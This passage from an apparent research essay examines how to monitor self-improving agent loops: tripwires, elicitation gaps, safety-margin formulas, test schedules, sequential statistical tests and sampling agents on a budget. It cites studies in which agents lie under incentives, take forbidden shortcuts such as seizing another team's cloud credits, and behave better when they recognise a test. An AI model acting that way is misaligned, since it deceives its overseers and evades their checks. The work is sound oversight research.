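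Persuasion is harder to test. On Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish strong models from one another and used simulated people as targets. A tripwire based on such a test would have fired but provided little information about the model's ability to manipulate real people.

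AI research ability raises a different problem in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents improve agents, because the developers want this ability to grow. If the loop works, a tripwire for it will probably fire eventually, so the developers need to commit beforehand to stopping when it does.

### Testing what agents do unprompted

The battery should test deception both as a capability, lying convincingly on request, and as a propensity, lying without being asked. KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), separates the two by running simulated customer service in two settings, one with an instruction to deceive and one with only an incentive. The institutions are fictional but the rules are real, so the scorer can compare a claim with the written rule instead of judging whether it sounds dishonest.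 *DecepEval* (2026) has more than 1,500 cases and varies the pressure on the agent, its incentives, its opportunities and the conflicts it faces.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did something similar for rule-breaking and power-seeking. Each of their seven tasks has an official route and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team. The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

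That figure depended mostly on whether the shortcut was useful. In the ordinary version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official route open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the count rose to 37. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official route first.

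This is relevant to open-ended loops because many of them favour tasks at the edge of what agents can do, where honest attempts will often fail. A propensity test in which the honest route always works would therefore examine the agents under unusually easy conditions. The size of the effect may be different in these loops, though, because it depends on how hard the shortcut was in the tasks tested.

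Rare behaviour also takes many runs to see. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. If an agent breaks the rules in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through 168 of them cleanly is

$$0.99^{168}\approx 0.18.$$

So nearly one in five such agents would show no bad behaviour in the test. Agents may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could do this, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

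### Why a quick test understates ability

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an agent does in a test and what it could do. An agent that has a skill may still fail the test because it ran out of time, had only one attempt, lacked a tool, misunderstood the prompt or refused. In a loop, the next generation may have more time or a better tool.

A model's score can depend heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in a version of SWE-bench with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the code around two of the models it tested and still treats its results as lower bounds. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR had earlier found that differences in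 elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on some agent tasks.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured two simple remedies at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave models a larger budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they let models submit more than one answer. These are the average gains for six models, in percentage points except where the benchmark has its own scale:

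| Benchmark | Token budget, usual → larger | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
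| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 (own scale) | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The first two budget effects also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. But scores improved on every benchmark when models could answer again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. An agent attacking a computer gets much of that feedback from whether the attack works.

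The cyber results are the most worrying for a tripwire. On 71 hidden-string exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. These tests therefore don't show where performance stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss a growing share of their ability. The same could happen within a loop if later agents improve mainly by managing long tasks better, because their scores on a short test may stay flat while their ability rises.

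Deep tests are expensive. Lin and colleagues estimate that their main experiments used 1,838 million tokens at a list price of 36,280 yuan, or about 20 yuan per million. At that rate, and at roughly seven yuan to the dollar, one cyber attempt that used all 50 million tokens would cost about $140. Five attempts at each of the 71 exercises could cost

$$71\times5\times\$140\approx\$50{,}000.$$

Many attempts would finish early, and prices differ between models. Even so, the $200 test in the example run covers only a shallow version of the whole battery, and supervisors would have to save the deep version for a few agents.

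Developers have other ways to narrow the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's list: fine-tuning the model on the skill in question, optimising the prompt, adding tools, and having several agents work together. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, so that testers don't mistake refusals for inability. The company quoted in the 2025 assessment says its testing effort should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. In an open-ended run, that effort should match the loop's own capacity to improve the agent. Rewriting the code around a fixed model more than doubled the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scores, so a test that leaves the agent's own code unchanged may badly underestimate its descendants.

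Skills from the archive could help in testing agents. Lin and colleagues gave other models written skills that one model had developed. One recipient, Qwen3.8-27B, gained 1.96 points on their trading score, nearly as much as the 2.19 it gained from fine-tuning on the first model's work. A smaller model gained almost nothing from the same skills. Still, giving an agent the best relevant skills from the archive takes few resources and approximates what the loop might do next.

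### Frozen copies at successive checkpoints

Repeated tests can show that an agent has improved without showing why. EvoPathBench is useful mainly because it addresses the cause of the improvement. It has 1,800 task streams, each with five trading episodes that an agent can learn from. The model stays fixed while the agent revises a memory or a written skill document. Lin and colleagues freeze the agent before the first episode and after each of the five, then test a read-only copy on episodes that it never learns from.

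The streams are split into three equal groups. The first tests whether learning generalises, with all five episodes involving the same kind of market. The second tests whether the agent forgets, with two episodes of one kind followed by three unrelated ones. In the third, the market's underlying rule reverses after three episodes. None of the methods reliably replaced the outdated rule.

Let $Y$ be the agent's test score, $Y_{\text{base}}$ the score of an agent that stored nothing, and $Y_{\text{off}}$ the score of the learning agent when the researchers withhold its stored material during the test. Two averages then separate the total gain from the part that depends on that material:

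$$\text{total gain}=\mathbb{E}[Y-Y_{\text{base}}],\qquad \text{effect of stored material}=\mathbb{E}[Y-Y_{\text{off}}].$$

The results for two ways of revising a skill document, SkillBoost and SkillOpt, show why both are necessary. The last three columns come from the streams that test forgetting:

| Method | Gain, similar markets | Gain, changed markets | Effect of document | Cases with a loss | Average loss | Average loss, worst tenth |
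|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 0 | 0 | – | 23.6% | 0.93 | 7.46 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 21.3% | 0.72 | 5.80 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 | 20.8% | 1.45 | 12.67 |

SkillBoost's document clearly helped, since the agent did worse without it. Withholding SkillOpt's document made almost no difference overall, so SkillOpt's gain in similar markets is weaker evidence of a useful skill.

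A supervisor could use the same comparison when an agent's cyber score jumps. If the score falls back when the supervisor withholds a newly written skill, that skill is probably the cause, and the next step is to find every other agent that has it. If the score stays high, the cause may be elsewhere in the agent. The supervisor can't withhold a change to the agent's own code and would have to undo it in the copy instead.

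Lin and colleagues emphasise that forgetting is concentrated in a minority of cases. For example, SkillOpt's performance fell slightly less often than that of the agent that stored nothing, but its worst losses were much bigger. However, the losses of the agent that stored nothing are similarly concentrated, which must come from chance differences between runs. Of the nine other methods, only SkillOpt had a higher average loss than that agent. Learning therefore explains only part of the concentration.

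They also tested safeguards that accept an update only if it improves results on earlier cases without making too many of them worse. With these safeguards, harmful accepted updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%. An update counted as harmful only if it lowered the trading score on unseen episodes. One that made an agent better at breaking into a broker's computer would count as an improvement if it also raised that score.

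The safeguards did little to improve the selection of updates. The check before acceptance agreed with the later test about 56% of the time, with or without them. They reduced errors mainly by rejecting more updates, and the rate at which agents saved updates fell by about 61 percentage points. In a run whose purpose is novelty, that is a large sacrifice for halving the errors, and the safeguards don't protect against a dangerous skill that the check doesn't measure.

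### Averages and individual agents

Suppose that 4,999 of the 5,000 agents in the example run solve two of fifty cyber exercises, and one solves forty. The archive's average is

$$\frac{4{,}999\times2+40}{5{,}000}\approx2.01.$$

A tripwire that fires when the average exceeds ten would not go off until more than 1,050 agents had the skill. One that fires when any tested agent exceeds ten would catch the first agent with the skill, if that agent was tested.

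Averages over tasks and attempts can mislead in the same way. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the overall rate of shortcuts was 5.1%, but the two Gemini models took them in about 17% of runs and the other eight models in 2.2%. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. In tests of capability, the best attempt is more informative than the mean, because an agent that completes an attack once in five attempts is capable of it.

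A sibling agent's test result is a poor substitute for testing the agent itself. When Lin and colleagues gave SkillOpt the same five episodes in a different order, its final result went from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 3.9. Results varied even for a single frozen agent. They ran one SkillBoost agent 50 times on one episode, where it beat the agent that stored nothing by 0.8 points on average but did worse in seven runs.

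## How often to test and where to set the threshold

The cyber tripwire described earlier fires when an agent solves more than ten of fifty exercises, but so far nothing justifies the number ten. To justify it, developers must start from a hazard level, the level of a skill that no agent may reach without extra safeguards. The trigger level, at which the agreed action starts, must be lower because tests understate ability and the training loop keeps running between tests.

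### The safety margin

Suppose the hazard level is 50% of the exercises and the elicitation gap is 10 points, so an agent that scores 25% might be able to solve 35%. The skill grows by at most 1 percentage point a day. Developers test every 7 days, a test takes 2 days, and people need 1 more day to respond.

In the worst case, an agent scores just below the trigger and the loop continues. The next test starts 7 days later, its results arrive on day 9, and the loop stops on day 10. By then the skill may have grown by 10 points, on top of the 10 that the first test missed. The first score must therefore have been at least 20 points below the hazard level. In general,

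$$\text{trigger}=\text{hazard level}-\text{gap}-\text{fastest growth}\times(\text{interval}+\text{test time}+\text{response time}),$$

which here gives

$$50-10-1\times(7+2+1)=30.$$

The trigger depends heavily on the interval and the growth rate:

| Days between tests | Trigger at 1 point a day | Trigger at 2 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 32% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% |
| 14 | 23% | 6% |
| 30 | 7% | none possible |

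In the last case, an agent that scores zero could pass the hazard level before anyone stops the loop.

A benchmark score can realistically rise by two points a day. The best agent's score in the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20% to 50% on a coding benchmark in about two weeks. Coding is not a dangerous skill in itself, but if it had been the monitored skill, weekly testing would have required a trigger of 20%. The starting agent already scored that high, so the tripwire would have fired before the first iteration.

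Developers can recover some of the margin by pausing the loop from the start of each test until they have responded to the result. The skill then grows only during the interval, and the trigger rises from 30% to 33%. However, the loop sits idle for 3 days out of every 10, which seems like a lot for 3 percentage points.

The growth rate is the easiest input to get wrong. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero and fastest in the middle. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of tasks solved. A score that rises by 0.2 percentage points a day at 5% would rise by about 1.05 points a day at 50%. A developer who treats the growth rate measured early in the run as the maximum will set the trigger far too high.

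The elicitation gap also varies. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated answers with feedback raised one score by 25 points. With a gap that large, the trigger in the example would be 15%.

The formula also doesn't account for chance. An agent that would solve 30% of such exercises in the long run will sometimes solve fewer on a test of fifty. A tripwire that fires at fifteen or more solved exercises would catch this agent only 55% of the time. One that fires at more than ten would catch it about 92% of the time, which is a decent argument for the number in the original example. Using more exercises would reduce missed detections without lowering the threshold so much.

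The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, already asks for a margin of this type. It says the margin should account for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and possible safeguard failures. But it sets no numbers, and companies rarely supply them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies it assessed scores below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. It also found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe", which don't provide a measurable hazard level from which to subtract a margin.

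### Why a jump defeats the margin

Suppose the best agent scores 25% in one test, and the next day one of its descendants finds a new way of combining tools and can solve 70%. The 30% trigger did not fire at the first test, and by the second the descendant is far above the hazard level. Lowering the trigger by the size of the jump, 45 points, would put it at −15%. Setting it at 25% would catch the ancestor, but only by stopping the loop at a level that had seemed normal.

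*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins partly because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. That is a good reason to set a margin that allows for faster growth than anyone has seen. But no margin is large enough for a sudden jump in capability unless the trigger is set so low that the training loop can hardly run.

More frequent testing can still limit how long a dangerous agent goes unnoticed. With weekly tests, a jump happens on average 3.5 days before the next test. The test takes 2 days and the response takes 1, so the total delay averages 6.5 days, during which the example run makes 3,250 new agents. Daily tests cut the total to 3.5 days and 1,750 agents. Even if a new test started every minute, the run would make 1,500 agents during the testing and response time. Once tests are daily, developers gain more from faster results than from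 a shorter interval.

### Choosing a clock

A cadence is how often tests run, and it doesn't have to be counted in days. These are four possible clocks for an open-ended loop, with illustrative settings:

| Clock | When the next test starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Every 7 days | Ignores changes in the loop's speed |
| Computing power | After each doubling of the total used | Progress per unit can change |
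| Generations | When a lineage is five generations past its last test | Some generations change far more than others |
| New cells | After 100 new kinds of behaviour enter the archive | Misses improvement within a known kind |

The margin formula works with any of them, as long as growth is measured in the same unit. But testing and response still take days. If a lineage produces a new generation every four hours, those 3 days amount to 18 generations, and a rule of testing every five generations makes the monitoring seem closer than it is.

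Scheduling tests by days is easiest for the people involved, who need to know when results will arrive. Scheduling by generations fits the way agents inherit skills. Scheduling by the number of new cells (the regions into which an archive sorts behaviour) leads to more frequent tests when the loop is exploring, which is when surprises are most likely. But that number depends on how the developers describe behaviour, and the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't sort its archive this way. A sensible compromise is to track two or three of these measures and test whenever any of them reaches its set interval.

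Computing power used to be the natural basis for scheduling tests of single models, because their abilities improved fairly predictably as training grew. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes earlier wording from the European code, which suggested assessments at milestones such as every two- to four-fold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). At that rate, a thousand-fold rise would involve five to ten assessments.

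Testing each time total computing power used grows by a fixed factor works badly for a loop that uses about the same amount every day, because the tests get further apart as the loop runs. If tests take place at each doubling of the total, they fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

The measure used to schedule tests matters even more. A schedule based on training compute would have triggered no tests during the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, because the model never changed. The compute that agents use when they run is a better measure but still unreliable, because the gain from a given amount depends on the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved far less without its archive of earlier agents. If a loop also rewrites its own procedure for making improvements, progress per unit of compute could rise during the run.

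The same problem affects AI regulation in general. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws largely assume progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning when the model is used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, along with other measurements. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other approaches. They note that Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses, and add that developers could game the measure. Perplexity would not change at all in a loop with a frozen model.

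### Tests that an event starts

Some changes are a good reason to test immediately, regardless of the schedule. The European Commission's code requires developers to update their risk report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. Serious incidents, near misses and better testing methods are also grounds for an update.

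A loop could have similar rules, such as testing an agent when it gains network access, when it outscores its parent by more than ten points, or when a new skill spreads to many lineages. The loop already records most of this information, so detecting these events takes almost no extra work. In Shao and colleagues' simulation of a customer-service agent, a test after the first unusually well-rated refund might have caught the change in behaviour before the next scheduled check.

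The rules have to be selective, because self-modifying agents change their tools all the time. If one in ten of the 500 daily newcomers in the example run wrote a new tool, testing each of them at $200 would cost

$$50\times\$200=\$10{,}000\text{ a day},$$

which is the whole testing budget. It would make more sense to reserve immediate tests for tools that give an agent access to something new. Scheduled tests also remain necessary, since a list of events covers only changes that somebody thought might matter.

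### False alarms

Frequent testing catches more real changes, but it also gives chance more opportunities to set off the alarm. Suppose a test wrongly reports a problem 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If developers run 20 such tests a week for 10 weeks, they should expect

$$20\times10\times0.05=10$$

false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in the first week is already $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$. A team that pauses the loop every week for nothing will probably start ignoring the tripwire or raise the threshold.

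The simplest correction is to divide the error rate by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each would have an error rate of 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This makes each test much less sensitive. For an agent that normally solves 20% of fifty exercises, the alarm level would rise from about 29% to about 40%, well above the 30% trigger in the example. An open-ended run also has no final number of tests to divide by.

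Two other methods avoid the need for a fixed total by combining evidence from successive tests.

### A cumulative-sum chart

Factories have used cumulative-sum charts since the 1950s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The chart adds up small deviations that would not be alarming on their own. To use one in a loop, a supervisor would:

1. Measure the normal level, $\mu$, and the usual random error before the loop starts.
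2. Choose an allowance $k$, normally half the size of the change worth detecting.
3. After each result $x_t$, update the running sum
$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k).$$
4. Sound the alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$, then investigate.

The sum never goes below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't cancel out later evidence. Suppose the normal rate of harmful compliance is 20%, the standard error of a test is 5 points, and a rise of 5 points is worth detecting. The allowance is then 2.5 points, and a common choice for the limit is four standard errors, or 20 points. Seven daily results might look like this:

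| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 21 | 24 | 27 | 23 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Running sum | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 12 | 15.5 | 21 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, even though no single result reaches 28.2%, the level that would trigger a one-off test with a 5% error rate.

With these settings and independent, normally distributed errors, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 338 tests on average. In the earlier example, the expected number of false alarms in 10 weeks falls from 10 to about 0.6. Detecting a rise of one standard error takes about eight tests on average, compared with about 25 for a single threshold with equally rare false alarms.

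Eight tests take eight days if the supervisor tests daily, but eight weeks if testing is weekly. This detection time has to replace the interval in the margin formula, so the chart is useful mainly when tests can be run every day. A single fixed threshold catches a big jump at least as quickly as the chart does, so a supervisor would want to use the threshold for jumps and the chart for drift.

Another difficulty is that agents in an open-ended loop are supposed to improve, so a chart of their general hacking skill will eventually set off an alarm simply because they are getting better at most things. The method works better for measurements that should stay flat, such as how often agents break rules. For a skill that grows, the supervisor can chart how much each gain exceeds the growth rate assumed in the margin. An alarm then means that the assumed rate was too low and the supervisor needs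 to lower the trigger.

### A test that stays valid at every look

An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher decides in advance how much data to collect and checks the result only once. A supervisor watching a loop wants to check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Some sequential tests, including one based on betting, allow this without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

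Suppose that developers accept an agent that breaks rules in at most 1% of runs and want to detect one that does so in 5%. The procedure is:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. After a run with a violation, multiply the stake by $0.05/0.01=5$.
3. After a clean run, multiply it by $0.95/0.99\approx0.96$.
4. Sound the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result for the bad agent divided by its probability for the acceptable one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

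$$0.01\times5+0.99\times\frac{0.95}{0.99}=1,$$

so the bet is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who starts with 1 in such a game, and can't go into debt, has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The supervisor can therefore look after every run, for as long as the loop continues, and the total chance of a false alarm for this agent stays at or below 5%.

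With these numbers, three violations in the first 47 runs would trigger the alarm, as would four in the first 87. Detecting an agent whose true violation rate is 5% takes at least 73 runs on average. The sequential test lets the supervisor keep checking as runs accumulate, but it is less sensitive than a one-off test if the supervisor stops after 30 runs. At that point, it usually needs three violations, while a one-off test would treat two as significant.

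Watching 20 behaviours this way would give at most one false alarm on average, however long the run lasted. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the supervisor could require each stake to reach 400 instead of 20, which roughly doubles the detection time.

The test works less well when an agent changes partway through. After 500 clean runs, the stake has shrunk to about a billionth. If the agent then starts breaking rules in 5% of runs, the alarm takes more than 500 further runs to sound, on average. The supervisor could shorten this delay by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then becomes a form of cumulative-sum chart, which will eventually produce a false alarm. The sequential test is therefore better for deciding whether one frozen agent is acceptable, and the chart is better for detecting a change in a lineage.

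### What current rules require

Official rules rarely set a testing interval suited to an open-ended loop. The European Commission's code no longer names a particular increase in computing power to trigger testing, and developers who sign it commit to lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, computing power, stage of development or access to tools. A framework document hosted by METR (2025) uses the same idea for both light and full evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying EU rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026.

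Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every 3 to 6 months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by the governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, also covers the timing and external review of these reports.

| Rule | What happens | How often |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Lighter tests | At trigger points chosen by the developer |
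| EU code | Full risk assessment | Before release and after material changes |
| EU code | Updated report on the most capable models on the market | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
| EU code | Review of the safety framework | At least every 12 months, sooner if there are grounds for doubt |
| Anthropic, version 3 of its policy | Risk report | Every 3 to 6 months |

These longer intervals are meant for reports on a few models. The example run makes about 90,000 agents in six months, so they would be useless for timing a tripwire's tests. The lighter tests in the EU code come closer, since a developer could define a trigger point as every hundred new cells or every new tool. The code may not cover loops with a frozen model, because it applies to models and not to the systems built from them. However, developers who follow it have to consider the foreseeable software around a model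 and the computing power available when it runs.

### The 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company adopted this rule in November 2026 as a first step and calls it an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait may lengthen, and that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

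Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, meant to stop the feedback from one model to the next from accelerating out of control. Unlike a tripwire, the wait has no threshold and applies even to a model that passes every test.

The estimated delay from the 14-day wait depends on the milestone, but no estimate is large. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid progress. It would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Using the group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep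 working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He calculates that even if all progress stopped during each wait, the waits for six generations of models would delay progress by only 84 days in total. This is a strong objection to treating the rule as a way to gain years, but a weaker objection to using it for the narrower aim of preventing a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one.

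Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Other research continues during the delay. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

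A waiting period is more useful for safety if testing has to happen during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register each version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a minimum period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Some problems, such as those involving memory or long tasks, may take longer to appear. The proposal would let training continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions.

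An open-ended loop could use the same principle by not letting a new agent become a parent until its test results are in and someone has had time to respond. In the example, that would add 3 days to each generation. If the test detected a dangerous jump in skill, the supervisor would know about it before the agent had any descendants. The loop could continue with older parents in the meantime. But every future parent would need a test, and the testing budget covers only a tenth of new agents.

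## Testing thousands of agents on a limited budget

When a laboratory can test only some of its agents, the choice of agents matters a lot, because the danger comes from the worst agent, not the average one. An agent is considered hazardous here if it has reached the hazard level for any capability or propensity that the full test covers. An archive of thousands may contain only a handful of hazardous agents.

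### What random testing can find

Suppose that 5 of the 5,000 agents in the example run are hazardous and that supervisors pick $n$ agents at random for the full test. Each hazardous agent escapes with probability $1-n/5{,}000$, so the chance of testing at least one of them is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{5{,}000}\right)^5.$$

To bring this to 95%, supervisors need to test about 2,250 agents, which is nearly half the archive. On the earlier budget of $10,000 a day, the job would take 45 days, and the loop would make another 22,500 agents in the meantime. The cost depends heavily on how rare the hazardous agents are:

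| Hazardous agents in the archive | Tests for a 95% chance of including one | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 290 | $58,000 |
| 5 | 2,250 | $450,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | $950,000 |

The table assumes that the full test never misses a hazardous agent. If the test detects a hazardous agent only 80% of the time, a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five takes about 2,800 tests instead of 2,250. If it detects one less than about 45% of the time, even testing the whole archive once gives less than a 95% chance.

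### What a clean result proves

Often the tests find no hazardous agents, and the supervisors need to know how common such agents could still be. If a share $p$ of agents is hazardous, the chance that $n$ random tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ clean tests supervisors can be 95% confident that the share is below $3/n$ (the "rule of three" in statistics).

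After 100 clean tests, up to 3% of agents could still be hazardous, or 15 of the 500 that the example run makes in a day. (The exact limit is 13, because the supervisors have already tested a fifth of that day's agents.) Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests in a very large population. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that the car is worth selling, or 300 million by the rule of three.

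The limit is weaker if the test misses some hazardous agents. If it detects 80% of them, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$. The limit also applies only to the population the supervisors sampled, not to agents that appear later.

### A cheap screen before the full test

Sheth and colleagues suggest supervising open-ended systems in layers, with light monitors that check everything and pass worrying cases to more expensive ones. To see what this could gain, double the testing budget to $20,000 a day. Spent entirely on random full tests, that covers 100 of the 500 newcomers, so any given hazardous agent has a 20% chance of getting one. A two-stage scheme spends the same money differently:

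1. Run a $2 screen on all 500 newcomers. This costs $1,000 and leaves enough for 95 full tests.
2. Give a full test to every agent that the screen flags, say 75 of them.
3. Give the other 20 full tests to random agents among the 425 that the screen passed.

If the screen flags 90% of hazardous agents, the chance that a given one gets a full test is

$$0.90+0.10\times\frac{20}{425}\approx0.905.$$

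That is more than four times the chance under random testing, but it is only the chance that a hazardous agent gets the full test. If the full test detects 80% of the hazardous agents it is run on, the scheme catches about 72% of all hazardous agents.

Two dollars buys a few short exercises or some multiple-choice questions, so expecting the screen to flag 90% of hazardous agents is probably optimistic. But even a useless screen that flagged 75 agents at random would leave each hazardous agent with a 19% chance of a full test, close to the original 20%. The screen improves on that 20% once it flags more than about 16% of hazardous agents. The main concern is a screen that consistently misses one kind of agent, such as those that do badly on knowledge questions but are good at breaking into servers. Each of those agents would have less than a 5% chance of a full test.

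Some evidence suggests that staged testing works on large collections of real models. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) searched four families of publicly available models, more than 2,000 in total, for the best performer on a mix of ordinary benchmarks. In its method, every model gets the same few questions, the field is immediately cut to 100, and the rest of the budget goes to separating the survivors. Because the questions are the same, no model gains an advantage by drawing easier ones. With an average of 50 questions per model, the winner's average rank in its family was between 1.6 and 3.6, compared with between 17 and 115 when the questions were divided equally among all the models.

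These models were independent uploads to a public website, not products of an open-ended loop, and the skills were common enough to show up in a few questions. A short screen may miss a hazardous skill that appears only in long tasks. Finding a model near the top may also be less useful to a supervisor than to a customer, because the best model could be the only one above a trigger level. In the Llama family, the models that the search picked averaged 73.6% and the best one available scored 74.7%, a difference that a customer would hardly notice.

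### Choosing by cell, lineage or recent change

Screening each agent costs money, whereas the loop's own records are free. If the loop sorts agents into cells by behaviour, supervisors can spread the tests across cells. Suppose a day's 500 newcomers fall into 100 cells and the budget allows one test in each. An agent alone in its cell is certain to be tested, compared with a 20% chance under random sampling. This covers unusual behaviour well, but it fails when a hazardous agent behaves ordinarily in every respect used to sort the agents. If it shares a cell with 49 harmless newcomers, its chance of being tested drops to 2%.

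Sampling by lineage means testing one or two agents from each branch of the family tree. It works well for skills that descendants inherit, because supervisors who find one agent with the skill know where to look for others. It fails when a skill appears in only one descendant. In the families that Kahana and colleagues searched, the best models didn't cluster near the common ancestor or along predictable paths, so a supervisor who sampled a few prominent branches could easily have missed them.

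Supervisors could also prioritise agents for testing if they differ most from their parents, such as those with the most new code or a new tool. Large changes are more likely to introduce something dangerous, but the size of a change is a crude guide to its effect. One line of code can give an agent network access, and one well-rated refund apparently changed the behaviour of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent. An unchanged agent can also become more dangerous if another agent improves a tool they share.

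### Choosing by predicted risk

Supervisors can combine the loop's records with the screen's results to predict how likely each agent is to be hazardous, then run more tests on the likeliest ones. This finds more hazardous agents per dollar, but it distorts any estimate of how common they are. Suppose that in the two-stage scheme, six of the 75 flagged agents prove hazardous in full tests and none of the 20 random ones do. Six out of 95 is 6.3%, which would suggest about 32 hazardous agents among the 500. That estimate is far too high because the supervisors chose most of the 95 for looking suspicious.

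The correction is to divide each finding by the probability that the agent had of being tested. If $y_i$ is 1 for a hazardous agent and 0 for a harmless one, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of a test, the estimated total is

$$\hat H=\sum_{i\ \text{tested}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

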